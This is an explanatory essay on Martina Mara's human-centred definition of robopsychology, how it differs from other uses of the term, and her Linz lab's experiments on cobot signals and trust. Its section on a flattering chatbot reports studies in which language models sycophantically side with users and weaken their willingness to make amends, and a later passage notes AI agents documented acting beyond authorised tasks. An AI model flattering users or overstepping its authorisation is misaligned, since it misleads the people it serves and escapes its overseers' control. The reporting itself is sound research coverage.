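# Martina Mara's definition of robopsychology as a research field

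## What Mara means by robopsychology

Robopsychology, as the Austrian psychologist Martina Mara uses the word, is the study of how people experience, perceive and interact with robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is a branch of human psychology, so its research subjects are people. A robopsychologist in this sense might study why a factory worker feels uneasy beside a robot arm, or why a small child asks how the voice assistant is doing. Mara has been professor of robopsychology at Johannes Kepler University Linz since April 2018, and she heads the Robopsychology Lab at the university's Linz Institute of Technology (LIT).

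### Asimov's word, turned around

The word is much older than the lab, and it originally meant nearly the opposite. Isaac Asimov coined it for the science fiction stories collected in *I, Robot*. Their recurring heroine, Dr Susan Calvin, first appears in "Liar!" (1941) and works as chief robopsychologist for a robot manufacturer. The robots in these stories have minds of a sort, which can go wrong. When a robot behaves in a way its makers did not expect, Calvin uses a mixture of mathematics and psychology to find out why.

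In *How Human Beings and Robots Can Work Together in Future* (2019), an interview for the magazine of the welding company Fronius, Mara credited Asimov with the term "robopsychology" but announced "a reversal in meaning", since her concern is human well-being rather than the psyche of the robots.

Mara's definition does not completely reverse Asimov's, because his robopsychology also covered people, above all their irrational fear that robots will turn on their creators, which he called the Frankenstein complex. Fear of robots is also one of Mara's research topics. She leaves out the robot's mind and makes the human side of Asimov's idea the whole subject.

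### From media audiences to robots

Mara studied media and their audiences before she studied robots. European Forum Alpbach's *Martina Mara* lists a degree in communication science from Vienna in 2008 and a doctorate in psychology from Koblenz-Landau in 2014. Her dissertation dealt with users' acceptance of humanlike machines, according to Ars Electronica's *Martina Mara at Humanizing AI, Midlife Crisis of the Digital Revolution, POSTCITY* (2019).

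From 2010 to 2018, Mara was a member of the Futurelab of Ars Electronica, an institution in Linz for art, technology and society. According to Ars Electronica's *Humanity & Robotinity*, the Futurelab works with companies that develop robots, rather than developing its own, and shows their robots to the public. In 2009, the year before she joined, it seated a geminoid, a remote-controlled android copy of a living person, in the museum café to study how guests reacted. Mara later recalled seeing many visitors recoil from the humanoid robots on show. Someone who encounters robots as public exhibits will probably come to ask how people perceive them, which is roughly what robopsychology studies.

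The label dates from these years too. The Alpbach biography lists Mara as "Key researcher, RoboPsychology" at the Futurelab from 2014, four years before she took the chair. But Ars Electronica's *Future Relations* (2015), an announcement of a talk for school pupils, still introduced her as a media psychologist.

### "Nobody" on the couch

Mara has explained the field mostly in short interview answers. One of the earliest interviews after her appointment is the Volkswagen Foundation's *We Need Human-centered Robotics*. It is undated, but it mentions her inaugural lecture of November 2018 and says that CoBot Studio, a research project that Ars Electronica (2019) presented to the press in August 2019, is about to start. When the interviewer asked who her patients were, Mara replied "Nobody", explaining that robots have no consciousness or psyche and that no prototype anywhere suggested this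 would change in the foreseeable future. She said her work centres on how humans experience robots and AI, and on how people need to shape these machines so that others will accept them.

In that answer, Mara excludes robot minds on the factual claim that there are none. She gives a different reason in Reisinger's *How Siri and Alexa bring back outdated gender stereotypes*, an undated interview for the German news site zeit.de, where she compared her field with occupational psychology, which is about the psyche of people at work and not about the desk. The comparison is the stronger reason, because the factual claim, which dates from around 2019, could in principle turn out wrong, whereas a psychologist can choose to study people regardless of what else has a mind. So the definition does not need the claim that machines lack a psyche, although Mara plainly believes it.

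Mara's robopsychology does include the effect that simulated emotion in machines has on people. In KUKA's *The robot should be a likeable tool* (2020), an interview first published in 2019 that appears on the robot manufacturer's blog, she saw no sign that anyone could ever build machines with real emotions, but said that engineers can simulate emotions and that the simulation affects people.

The most scholarly of these statements is a chapter in a German volume on social robots, meaning robots built to interact with people. In *Soziale Robotik und Roboterpsychologie* ("Social robotics and robopsychology"), Mara and Leichtmann (2021) argue that a social robot has to deal with humans whatever its job. Psychology, as the science of human thinking, feeling and behaviour, therefore has something to offer the people who study and build such robots. The chapter introduces topics including anthropomorphism,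 anxiety about technology and trust in robots. It then explains how psychologists measure them, because readers need to know the method behind a finding to judge it.

It closes with the question "Brauchen Roboter Psychotherapie?" (do robots need psychotherapy?). Mara and her co-author Benedikt Leichtmann use it to address popular misconceptions about their field, then turn to a question they consider real, the promise and risks of using robots as tools in therapy for people. They cite, among other works, Shibata's study of a robotic seal in dementia care.

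In 2022, when the lab opened the exhibition *Me and the Machines* with the Ars Electronica Center, Ars Electronica summarised the lab's work since 2018 under three questions: how people experience intelligent machines, how they behave towards them, and how technology developers take account of different groups' needs. Acceptance had been the stated target in the Volkswagen Foundation interview but was not in this summary, and in the accompanying conversation Mara called it "often too simplistic a goal".

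### Object, range and purpose

Together, these statements define the field by what it studies, which machines it covers and what the research is for. Someone could accept one part and reject another, so it helps to consider them separately.

For Mara, robopsychology studies how people think, feel and behave around machines. Thinking covers what people believe a robot can do or is about to do, and feeling covers unease, comfort or the sense of being dominated. As an example of behaviour, Mara told KUKA that people in tests tend to quickly stop cooperating with a robot when they cannot tell whether it has finished its task or is waiting for input.

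Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, is involved in all of this. It takes very little to trigger it. Mara told Reisinger that a robot vacuum cleaner rolling towards someone can seem to do so on purpose, and that a simple social relationship has then already begun. After a short time with Alexa, her four-year-old daughter started asking, "Mummy, how is Alexa?", and Mara banned the device from the flat. A psychologist can study the child's attribution of feelings to Alexa without considering whether the device has a psyche.

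Mara's robopsychology covers virtual as well as physical robots. In the 2019 Fronius interview, she counted voice assistants as "virtual robots" and said they had already reached people's homes, while most people had hardly any experience with physical robots beyond vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. She also mentioned hospital transport robots, driverless cars and cobots, which are collaborative robots built to work beside people without a safety cage. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *Robots Talking to Me* documents the lab's exhibition at the 2020 Ars Electronica Festival, which covered both how a cobot can signal what it will do next and when people trust a synthetic voice.

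Chatbots have since become more central to Mara's work. The publications that Johannes Kepler University Linz lists for her include a 2025 paper on what predicts customers' acceptance of chatbots in banking, and in October 2025 she gave a talk on the risks and side effects of simulated humanness in chatbots. According to an April 2026 paper included in the university's profile of the lab, people's knowledge of AI predicts their tendency to anthropomorphise a language model better than their personality traits do. These systems have no bodies, but people have to deal with them, as they do with a robot arm. That seems to be the working criterion for what falls within the field, though Mara has not put it in those words.

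The purpose is technology shaped around human needs. Mara spelled out which needs she means when Jungnikl-Gossy (2023), in *Hat künstliche Intelligenz mehr Hirn als unser Hausverstand?* ("Does artificial intelligence have more brains than our common sense?"), asked her what a human-centred future with robots should look like. She named three basic psychological needs and said how AI touches each of them:

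- Autonomy is the power to decide on one's own actions. Algorithms now at least suggest more and more of people's everyday decisions.
- Competence is the wish to be good at something. An AI system can analyse an X-ray faster than a doctor, which raises the question of how the skills of the two can best complement each other.
- Social relationships come into play when applications converse in natural language. Some act like a girlfriend, Mara said, while they take everything the user tells them as data and mirror it back.

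These needs make the purpose more specific, because a machine can please its users and still fail to meet one of the three. They do not settle every case, however. In the same conversation, Mara said that she is unsporting and would gladly use an app that manipulated her into exercising, and she asked what happens if a fully autonomous person decides to be influenced. Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher of technology who shared the interview, agreed that deciding for oneself is better, but pointed out that the decision may itself be the product of influence. Neither he nor Mara claimed to have a single right answer.

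Her views on design also belong under purpose. In slides for a talk on care robots in *Der Pflegeroboter* ("The care robot"), Mara (2018) set out an early version of these views. She argued that robots should remain clearly recognisable as machines and complement people instead of replacing them, and that the ideal might be a "likeable tool". She based part of her case on a European Commission survey of 26,751 people, in which 52 per cent named space exploration as a priority for robots and 4 per cent named the care of children and the elderly. Sixty per cent said robots should be banned from such care.

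A survey like that can show where people do not want robots, but not that a tool-like robot is the right one to build. A researcher could agree with Mara about what robopsychology studies and how broad it is, yet disagree with her on this point. Hiroshi Ishiguro, the roboticist behind the geminoid in the café, also wants to learn about people, and told Ars Electronica that he uses very humanlike robots to test his hypotheses about what a human is. Mara said for the same anniversary series that replicating humans and animals "will not be the solution for robotics".

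### One chair, two names

Official documents describe Mara's professorship in two ways. The Alpbach biography and the Fronius magazine call her professor of robopsychology. A later biography, supplied with Mara's *The Future is Cognitive*, an abstract for a talk to industry, calls her professor of the psychology of artificial intelligence and robotics. The longer title was already in use in 2018, so it does not appear to be a renaming in response to the AI boom. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *LIT Inaugural Lectures* (2018) listed her under "Psychology of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" on 5 November 2018, seven months after she took up the post, and gave her affiliation on the same page as the LIT Robopsychology Lab. The later biography also dates the longer title from 2018.

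So both names appear to have been in use from the first year, though neither document gives a reason. The longer name states the range that the shorter one leaves out, and AI was part of the lab's remit from the beginning. The July 2018 advertisement for a research post, Johannes Kepler University Linz's *UniversitätsassistentIn mit Diploma/Master* (2018), was for someone to investigate psychological questions of robotics and artificial intelligence.

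The Fronius magazine (2019), Jungnikl-Gossy's magazine (2023) and the online profile that reprints the zeit.de interview all call the chair the first of its kind in the world. In all three, the claim appears in the editorial text rather than in Mara's answers, and none gives evidence for it. The chair may well be the first with that title, but its research would not be the first of its kind, since psychologists were studying how people respond to computers long before 2018, and other scholars had already used the word robopsychology in their own senses.

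### Neighbouring fields

Two larger fields overlap with robopsychology. In human-robot interaction (HRI), engineers, computer scientists, designers and social scientists design and study encounters between people and robots. Human-centred AI is an approach to designing and judging AI systems by the needs, abilities and control of the people they affect. TU Clausthal's *Human-AI and Human-Robot Collaboration Laboratory*, which follows a 2019 formulation by Riedl, adds that designers should treat an AI system as part of a larger social and technical system. On this view, the machine must understand the sociocultural side of human behaviour and be understandable to the people who deal with it.

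Mara told the Volkswagen Foundation that developers had concentrated on robots that can read people, but that people also need to be able to tell what a robot will do next. Her inaugural lecture was titled "Towards a Human-Centered Age of AI and Robotics", and her field has nearly the same purpose as human-centred AI. Human-centred AI is a way of building and assessing systems, while robopsychology can provide some of the evidence this work needs about what people understand, feel and do.

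Robopsychology and HRI overlap in subject matter, but HRI draws on many disciplines and concentrates on robots, while robopsychology is a single discipline that also covers software without a body. It contributes psychological theory and methods. Mara and Leichtmann cite, for example, Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment on how people interpret moving shapes, Hall's 1966 book on personal space, Rotter's 1967 scale for trust between people, and Rosenthal's 1966 work on how experimenters distort their own results. These works all predate social robots, but psychologists can apply them to robots with some adaptation. The lab says it prefers experiments that test cause and effect and aims to produce, among other things, evidence-based guidelines for designers.

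Mara would like psychologists to be involved earlier in the development of technology. She complained to Reisinger that companies often develop a new gadget first, and that social scientists or psychologists assess how people will cope with it only at the end. The lab's position within the university suits her aim. It belongs to the Institute of Technology, and the university's Institute of Psychology lists it as a close collaborator rather than one of its own four departments. The lab's researchers publish at the main engineering and design conferences, including the 2026 meetings on human-robot interaction and human-computer interaction.

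Psychologists at the University of Graz do research very close to Mara's programme for physical robots, but call it human-robot interaction. At their *RoboLAB*, which belongs to work and organisational psychology, they study how people react to robots and draw up recommendations for human-centred design.

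## How Mara's definition differs from other uses of the word

Asimov's meaning is still in use. In Discover's *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, Andrea Kuszewski, who gives robopsychology as her job, loosely defines it as the study of the "personality and behavior of intelligent machines". After working to make humans "less like robots", she began to wonder whether the same approach to learning would work on actual robots. Mara's definition instead covers the study of the people who deal with such machines. Most academic definitions fall somewhere between Kuszewski's and Mara's, and they also differ from one another.

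### Robotic psychology

In *Person-robot interactions from the robopsychologists' point of view*, published fourteen years before Mara took up her chair, Libin and Libin (2004) proposed looking at relationships between humans and robots in psychological rather than technological terms. They used "robotic psychology" for the study of individual differences in how people interact with robots, and of the diversity of the robots themselves. They used "robopsychology" for the study of the compatibility of people and "artificial creatures", and of the psychological mechanisms that animate a piece of technology and give it what they call a robot's "personality". By these definitions, Mara's field is mostly robotic psychology.

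Mara's field includes the Libins' study of robot personality if they mean a personality that people attribute to a robot, as Mara's daughter did when she asked how Alexa was, because that is anthropomorphism. It excludes that study if they mean a property of the robot itself. Their phrase "animation of the technological entity" could mean either, so it is unclear how much of their robopsychology Mara leaves out.

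The Libins did not strictly separate the two names. In another abstract on the same programme, they described compatibility as the subject of robotic psychology. Duradoni (2021), in *Robotic Psychology*, drew on their work and treated the two names as synonyms. So Mara was not departing from a settled academic usage.

Mara and the Libins differ more clearly in the machines they study. The Libins separated assisting robots, which work in industry, medicine or the military, from robots for social, educational, therapeutic and entertainment purposes, and were mainly interested in the second group. In their own study, they tried a robotic cat with children, younger and older adults, and elderly people with dementia. Mara's cobots and hospital transport robots would count as assisting robots, and a chatbot doesn't clearly fit either group.

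The Libins also wanted to use robots as treatment, which they called robotherapy. In Duradoni's review of this use, about half the reports on anxiety found that a robot reduced it, and the rest found no significant effect. Few of the studies in the review were randomised controlled trials. Mara's topics also include therapy, but only as one of many situations in which people meet robots.

### Of, for and by

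Krägeloh and colleagues (2022) argued that it was time for psychology to recognise robopsychology as a sub-discipline. To check whether it already had one, they collected 127 names of sub-disciplines and interest groups from the sections of a large psychology journal, the divisions of the American Psychological Association and the titles in a database of nearly 2,300 journals. The list includes aviation psychology, cyberpsychology and the psychology of eating behaviour, but none of the names mentions robots.

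A search like this finds associations and journals but would miss a single chair or laboratory. Krägeloh and colleagues did know about the Linz lab, and cited its website as an example of researchers using "robopsychology" interchangeably with "robotic psychology". That description is fair by the Libins' definitions, although it does not mention that Mara had deliberately reversed the older meaning. Krägeloh and colleagues also accepted that many individual studies existed, but found that an organised body of theory and methods was lacking.

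Their own definition is the psychology "of, for, and by" robots, robotics and AI, a formula they adapted from an existing definition of robophilosophy. They explain the prepositions as follows:

- "Of" refers to the psychological implications of encountering robots and AI, and to people's views of the technology.
- "For" refers to what psychology can contribute to the design of these machines and to their introduction into society.
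- "By" refers to fundamental changes that the technology may bring about in psychology itself. AI might eventually take part in the discipline.

The first two are close to what Mara studies and why she studies it. But the abstract of the same article describes a field that also covers the study "of robots and AI themselves", while the explanation of "of" mentions only people's encounters and views. The broader wording may be deliberate, because elsewhere in the article the authors look for a sub-discipline that treats robots as "experimental subjects" and do not find one. They seem to have wanted the field to include the study of machines, but they did not assign a preposition to it. Mara's definition is narrower, but it makes clear whether a study of a robot's own behaviour belongs in the field.

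"By" has no counterpart in Mara's definition. The idea is less remote than it may have seemed in 2022, since researchers now debate whether language models can stand in for human participants in psychological studies. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives one reason for caution, as its title suggests. Such substitutes would be a particular problem in Mara's field, because a simulated participant cannot show how a person experiences a machine unless someone has already compared the simulation with people.

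### Machine psychology

The study of AI systems themselves is now called machine psychology. In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues proposed treating large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as participants in psychology experiments. The researcher varies the model's input, records its output, and infers how it solves the task. This differs from a benchmark, which measures how well a model performs, and from interpretability research, which examines the inside of the network.

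The reasoning is the same as in an experiment on people. A model that has a certain ability should respond differently from one that lacks it, and the experimenter needs a control condition to rule out other causes of the expected response. Early experiments of this kind found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made some of the errors of judgement that are typical of people. These errors had largely disappeared in later models. The later models may reason better, but their training data may also have included the classic tasks, so Hagendorff and colleagues recommend new wordings and many variants of each task.

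They are also wary of simply asking a model about itself, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason. The researchers had language models fill in personality questionnaires and then do five tasks adapted from research on human behaviour, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the same direction as in humans, when chance alone would give 50. This shows that a questionnaire that works on people cannot be assumed to work on a language model. The result may not hold for newer systems, however, because the largest models tended to do better and one was clearly above chance.

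More recent work extends the approach to AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions instead of just answering. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that researchers should test agents as psychologists and biologists test people and animals, by changing the surroundings and watching how the behaviour changes. They give the example of two human negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and finding shared interests, the other by making threats. A score based on the discount alone would rate both negotiators equally.

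The machine is the participant in all of this work, whereas in one of Mara's experiments a human participant responds to a situation that includes a machine.

### A chatbot that flatters its user

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, and the chatbot assures them that they did nothing wrong. A machine psychologist would study how often the model takes the user's side and why, while a robopsychologist in Mara's sense would study how the reassurance affects the user.

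Han and colleagues asked the machine psychologist's question when they tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They gave each model a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer and recorded its choice. Then they presented the dilemma again after a user's opposing opinion and checked whether the model switched sides. The test can run without a human participant. Telling models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores on the questionnaire but had no significant effect on how readily they switched sides.

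Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. For the machine side, they tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did on average. The test material included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

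To test the effects on people, the team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most lifelike, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering one felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering models more and were keener to use them again. These are ratings and intentions after a single interaction, so they do not show whether people's relationships suffered.

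Cheng and colleagues found that knowing the adviser was a machine did not protect participants from its flattery, which complicates Mara's view that robots should remain clearly recognisable as machines. They varied whether a reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and in another experiment they told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Neither change made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. However, the participants were reading text about an imagined conflict, not interacting with a robot in person.

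*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that after a flattering exchange with a chatbot, people expected to need more effort to feel understood by those closest to them and felt less need to discuss their dilemma further. Mara counts social relationships among the basic needs that technology should respect. Researchers could not find an effect like this by testing the chatbot alone.

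Mara's definition leaves the machine's behaviour out as a subject of research, but a study of people often needs facts about it. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, since otherwise they could have learned little about real chatbots from its effect on people. Similarly, a psychologist has to know how reliable a system is to judge whether someone trusts it too much.

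### If machines had a psyche

When Mara said that robots have no psyche, she pointed out that no prototype suggested otherwise, which is weak evidence about later systems. Cherep and colleagues warn that failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent, citing the history of animal research, where poor methods often led scientists to underestimate what animals could do. They mean capacities that show in behaviour. Consciousness might not show in behaviour at all, which makes it harder to say confidently that a system is conscious or that it is not.

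Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious. Some think that consciousness requires a living body, so no computer program will ever have it. Others think that the right kind of information processing would be enough, so a future system could be conscious even if present ones are not. A third group doubts that any available test could show whether a system is conscious, because a language model learns from people's descriptions of their experiences and can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has experiences itself.

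Mara's definition would still hold if a later voice assistant had feelings. A child's question about how it was would then have a true answer, but a psychologist could still study why the child asked, and whether the child would have asked the same of a device that felt nothing. Psychologists already study how people perceive other people, who have minds.

Like Mara's robopsychology, machine psychology does not require researchers to decide first whether machines have minds. Hagendorff and colleagues justify using psychological terms for language models by arguing that the terms help explain behaviour, even where nothing in the network directly corresponds to them.

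If machines had needs of their own, the field's purpose of shaping technology around human needs would be open to question. Designers might have to consider the machines' needs as well, and it would no longer be obvious that a robot should be a "likeable tool".

### Fear of the system itself

Mara also said in the Volkswagen Foundation interview that nobody has to be afraid of an AI system itself, only of how people use it and what false assumptions they may feed into it. Her reason was that people produce the data from which an algorithm learns and also set its goals. The interviewer had brought up Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could one day wipe out humanity. Mara replied that there was "an absurd back and forth" between people like Hawking, who predict dystopia, and people like Mark Zuckerberg, who believe that AI will solve all of humanity's problems, and that one should be wary of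 both.

Her main example was recruitment software that learns from past data that women are less often engineers, and then screens them out. Her argument works well for such a system because it sorts applications, and the fault can be traced to the data and to the company that relied on them. Cherep and colleagues call systems that turn an input into an output in one step "static", and contrast them with agents, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from their design. In 2026, developers and independent evaluators documented AI agents acting outside the tasks that people had authorised. So people can set a system's goals without being able to count on how it will pursue them. Stretching "false assumptions" to include these cases, on the grounds that people also chose the training methods, would make the phrase cover almost any machine fault and offer little reassurance.

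Mara's later statements are more measured. In the 2023 conversation with Jungnikl-Gossy, she spoke of "realistic risks" as well as realistic opportunities, and described AI as a statistical tool that learns from data and makes predictions. She also said that people constantly ask her when the Terminator is coming. Her lab had analysed 10,000 media images of AI and found that humanlike and threatening depictions were the most common, while people doing something with AI appeared much less often. In the abstract for her 2024 talk to industry, Mara called for less mystification when people talk about AI, because users without technical expertise often have false expectations of it. She made these remarks before the incidents of 2026, so she was not judging those incidents.

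Fear of machines is a proper subject for robopsychology whether or not the fear is justified. But Mara also judged the fear in the 2019 Fronius interview, when she said that media images of humanlike robots create "false anxiety". Robopsychologists can measure the anxiety and test whether such images cause it, but to call it false, they also need evidence about what the machines do.

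## How the Linz lab studies people working with robots

Mara's group, the LIT Robopsychology Lab, mostly uses the methods and statistics of quantitative psychology. According to its statement of method, the group works in the laboratory because researchers can control what happens to each participant there, and in the field because those results are more likely to hold in everyday life. While still forming hypotheses, the researchers also use qualitative methods and involve future users or members of the public in the research.

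The fieldwork includes studies of exoskeletons, wearable supports that reduce strain on the body. One study, listed in the LIT Robopsychology Lab's *HRI 2021* (2021), examined whether comfort, relief from strain and fit with the task made supermarket workers want to use the device after trying it. The lab's main experiments on cobots took place in virtual or partly virtual environments.

### Understanding in both directions

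The cobot experiments grew out of an argument that Mara, Sciutti, Tagliasco and Sandini made in 2018. People who work together constantly read each other's movements. Someone watching a colleague lift a box can tell roughly how heavy it is and perhaps where it is going. The four researchers wanted robots to both read and send such cues, so that people can anticipate what the machine will do. They called this humanising the interaction, and stressed that the robot need not look human or simulate emotions.

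Some evidence suggests that robots' gestures are harder to understand than people's. Krenn, Reinboth and colleagues (2021), in *It's your turn!*, cite an experiment by Quintero and others in which people misread 28 per cent of a robot arm's pointing gestures. The robot misread 2 per cent of people's gestures, and people misread 10 per cent of one another's.

In an article for the magazine ERCIM News, Mara linked the argument to trust, using the American Psychological Association's definition: the degree to which one party feels able to depend on another to do what they say they will do. By that definition, people should trust a cobot more when they can predict its next move. They may learn to do so through long experience, but Mara wanted cobots that untrained people could understand from the start.

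Psychologists call this the cognitive route to trust, because it depends on how competent and reliable the other party seems, while the affective route depends on how friendly they seem. Mara told Ars Electronica that her team did not want "cute, kindly robots" at work because it was aiming for informed trust, not blind trust. Other researchers have tried adding a friendly face to a robot arm with coloured lights. In *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays* (2025), an experiment with 18 participants, the arm seemed more interactive when it had the animated face.

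Two of Mara's co-authors have since set a much higher requirement for mutual understanding. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) think the deepest forms of collaboration will require robots that learn from their own experience and have a cognitive architecture with the same structure as a human's. Mara's experiments require only a robot whose behavior people can interpret, however it works internally.

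### A robot that announces its next move

Mara and her partners tested the idea in CoBot Studio, a publicly funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022. They built a virtual copy of CHIMERA, a robot arm on a mobile platform. *CoBot Studio VR* explains that virtual reality (VR) let them assign people at random to different signals without endangering anyone or rebuilding the robot.

To test whether a robot that signals its next move makes its human partner more comfortable, an experimenter has to choose a signal, a comparison and a measure of comfort. Mara, Busch and Meyer (2023), in *Praxis-Guidelines zur Gestaltung von Mensch-Roboter-Zusammenarbeit* ("Practical guidelines for designing human-robot collaboration"), describe an experiment of this kind in which 122 people guessed where a moving robot was heading. For one group, the robot moved its arm to indicate the distance to its destination.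 A second group saw a light signal, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers compared how often each group guessed correctly over six rounds. They also asked participants how understandable, predictable and trustworthy the robot was, and whether they would want to use it.

These measures do not include comfort. Mara's plan in ERCIM News included perceived safety, which comes closer, but the guidelines give no result for it. So the experiment can show whether signals help people understand and trust a robot, which is not quite the same as feeling comfortable with it. Researchers can measure comfort, however. *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality* (Leichtmann, Meneweger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment that recorded the smallest distance from an industrial robot at which people still felt comfortable. That distance shrank with repeated encounters.

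The arm movement worked best. People who saw it without the light guessed correctly 65 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups, and the control group managed 46 per cent. They were also more willing to use the robot than people who saw only lights or no signal. With or without the light, the movement made the robot easier to understand, and this in turn went with higher trust. (One sentence in the guidelines denies any difference in understandability, but it probably means predictability, on which the groups did not differ.)

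The predictability ratings don't fit Mara's argument well. She expected people to trust a robot more if they could foresee its actions, and the arm movement did help them guess where the robot was going. Yet they did not rate the robot as more predictable, so the gain in trust seems to have come from a sense of understanding it. This explanation is less certain than the effect on guessing. The researchers assigned the signals at random, so they can attribute the better guesses to the arm movement. But the same person rated both understanding and trust, and someone who likes a robot may rate it higher on both.

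In a test at close range, the robot turned its gripper or the base of its arm towards an object before reaching for it. People could then tell earlier which object it would pick, and found the robot easier to understand. They did not trust it significantly more, so either better understanding does not always increase trust or the effect was too small to detect.

Krenn and colleagues analysed another of the virtual games, set in a rubber duck factory. The researchers told participants only to watch the robot and help if needed. The robot packed a few parcels and then stopped, and the participant had a minute to realise that it was their turn. In this game, the arm signal was pointing first at the person and then at the parcel, and the light signal was a series of blue arrows running down the gripper. The table compares the first-round results with those of the guessing game.

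| Signal | Correct guesses of destination | Packed the parcel in time | Packed it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 31 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Arm | 65% | 31 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Light | 52% | 20 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Arm and light | 55% | 30 of 35 | 12 of 35 |

Nearly everyone in the duck factory worked out what to do, even when the robot just stopped, so a signal could not improve the results much. The combined signal got more people to act immediately, but that group also had the most failures. It had only five, so the difference in failures could easily be due to chance.

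In the video recordings, participants tended to take the arrows as a request to hand the parcel to the robot. Among people who did not act at once, the researchers counted 10 instances of someone looking around for a signal when the robot gave none, 11 when it used the light, and none when it used only the arm.

Mara and colleagues recommend movement over light, partly because factories are already full of lights and sounds. Lights may still work well in other designs. In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2021), a ring of lights near the gripper was the most noticeable signal and the one participants least often confused with others, although they also rated some movements highly. Lights can be easy to see but hard to interpret, as the arrows were.

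### Humanlike movement and the uncanny valley

The guidelines also advise engineers to make a robot's movements as human as possible. That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments did not test how human a movement has to be. The advice also seems at odds with Mara's view that robots should remain recognisable as machines, although a gripper arm can point at a parcel and still clearly be a machine.

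The difficulty is greater for robots that look like people. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, which dates from 1970, people like a robot better the more human it looks, until it looks almost human and strikes them as eerie. The valley is the resulting dip in a graph of liking against human likeness. Liking would rise again for a perfect copy of a human, but Mara asked in her 2018 slides on care robots whether anyone wants such copies.

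In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled ratings from earlier studies to look for the uncanny valley curve. People liked moderately humanlike robots better than very machine-like ones, which matches the first part of the curve. Too few studies had used robots that looked almost human to confirm or rule out the expected drop in liking for them.

Mara's own experiments have dealt more with what makes a robot eerie than with the shape of the uncanny valley curve. Her university's publication list includes a 2015 field experiment with Markus Appel in which science fiction made android robots seem less eerie. In a 2016 study that Mara mentions in the slides, people found the idea of a robot with feelings significantly eerier than the idea of a robot as a tool. This finding supports her "likeable tool" idea better than the uncanny valley does, because it concerns the robot's supposed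 mind, not its looks. But the participants were judging an idea and might react differently to a robot in the room.

### Where people want robots

Mara used a 2012 Eurobarometer survey to argue against humanlike care robots. Her slides show that 50 per cent of respondents named manufacturing as a priority for robots and 22 per cent named health care. When asked where robots should be banned, 34 per cent named education and 27 per cent health care, but only 4 per cent manufacturing. Mara concluded that people are most sceptical about robots in social and communicative roles.

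The answers about bans support her more strongly than the answers about priorities, which only show what people put first. The percentages add up to about 250, so respondents could evidently name several areas, and someone who chose space, manufacturing and rescue work may have had no objection to a robot in a hospital. Neither question measures trust, since a person might trust a robot to lift a patient safely and still want a human to do it.

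The lab's publications also cite more recent surveys of narrower groups. In a 2022 industry survey that Mara and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of 100 specialists and managers favoured more use of robots. Leichtmann and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 500 factory workers, some of whom worried that robots would change their jobs or disrupt their work. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not prove that managers and workers disagree, but a company that consults only its managers could easily miss the workers' concerns. Neither survey shows whether Europeans have changed their minds about robots in care.

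### From the virtual robot to the real one

Mara wrote in ERCIM News that she planned to finish CoBot Studio by testing the findings on signals with a physical robot. The last two studies instead used the signals that had worked best and varied the introduction people received before the game. The evidence that the arm movement worked better than the light therefore comes only from the virtual robot.

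According to *Comparing VR and MR Setups for Human-Robot Interaction Studies* (2025), 42 people took part in VR and 68 in mixed reality, which combines real and virtual objects. The mixed reality group played with the real robot, CHIMERA, to collect virtual algae in Deep Space 8K, a room at the Ars Electronica Center with projections 16 metres wide on the wall and floor.

Leichtmann and colleagues analysed data from 61 of the 68 participants, excluding the rest because of simulation sickness, technical errors or careless answers. About half watched a 55-second introduction covering safety and technical details. The others watched a three-and-a-half-minute one that also explained the robot's signals and the gestures it could recognise.

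Trust in the physical robot rose after the introduction and stayed at about that level until the end of the game. The longer introduction did not raise trust significantly more, although people found it much more helpful. Leichtmann and colleagues attribute the rise to the introductions. But the study had no comparison group without an introduction, so a few more minutes beside the robot might have had the same effect.

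In interviews with 37 participants, the team found much confusion that a trust rating would not show. People could not tell whether the robot had noticed their gesture or was still processing it, and some wondered whether it was acting at random. Some were confused by lights on its base that showed only whether it was moving or still. Even people who had seen the longer introduction worked out the gestures by trial and error. Leichtmann and colleagues suggest letting people practise the gestures during the introduction.

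The participants were not typical of the people who will work with cobots. About 82 per cent had a university degree and 90 per cent had never dealt with a manufacturing robot. The museum may also have attracted people particularly interested in technology.

The sample was also small, a common weakness in this kind of research. In a 2022 paper, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara warned that HRI user studies may not produce the same results when other researchers repeat them. One cause is low statistical power. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the size of those they find.

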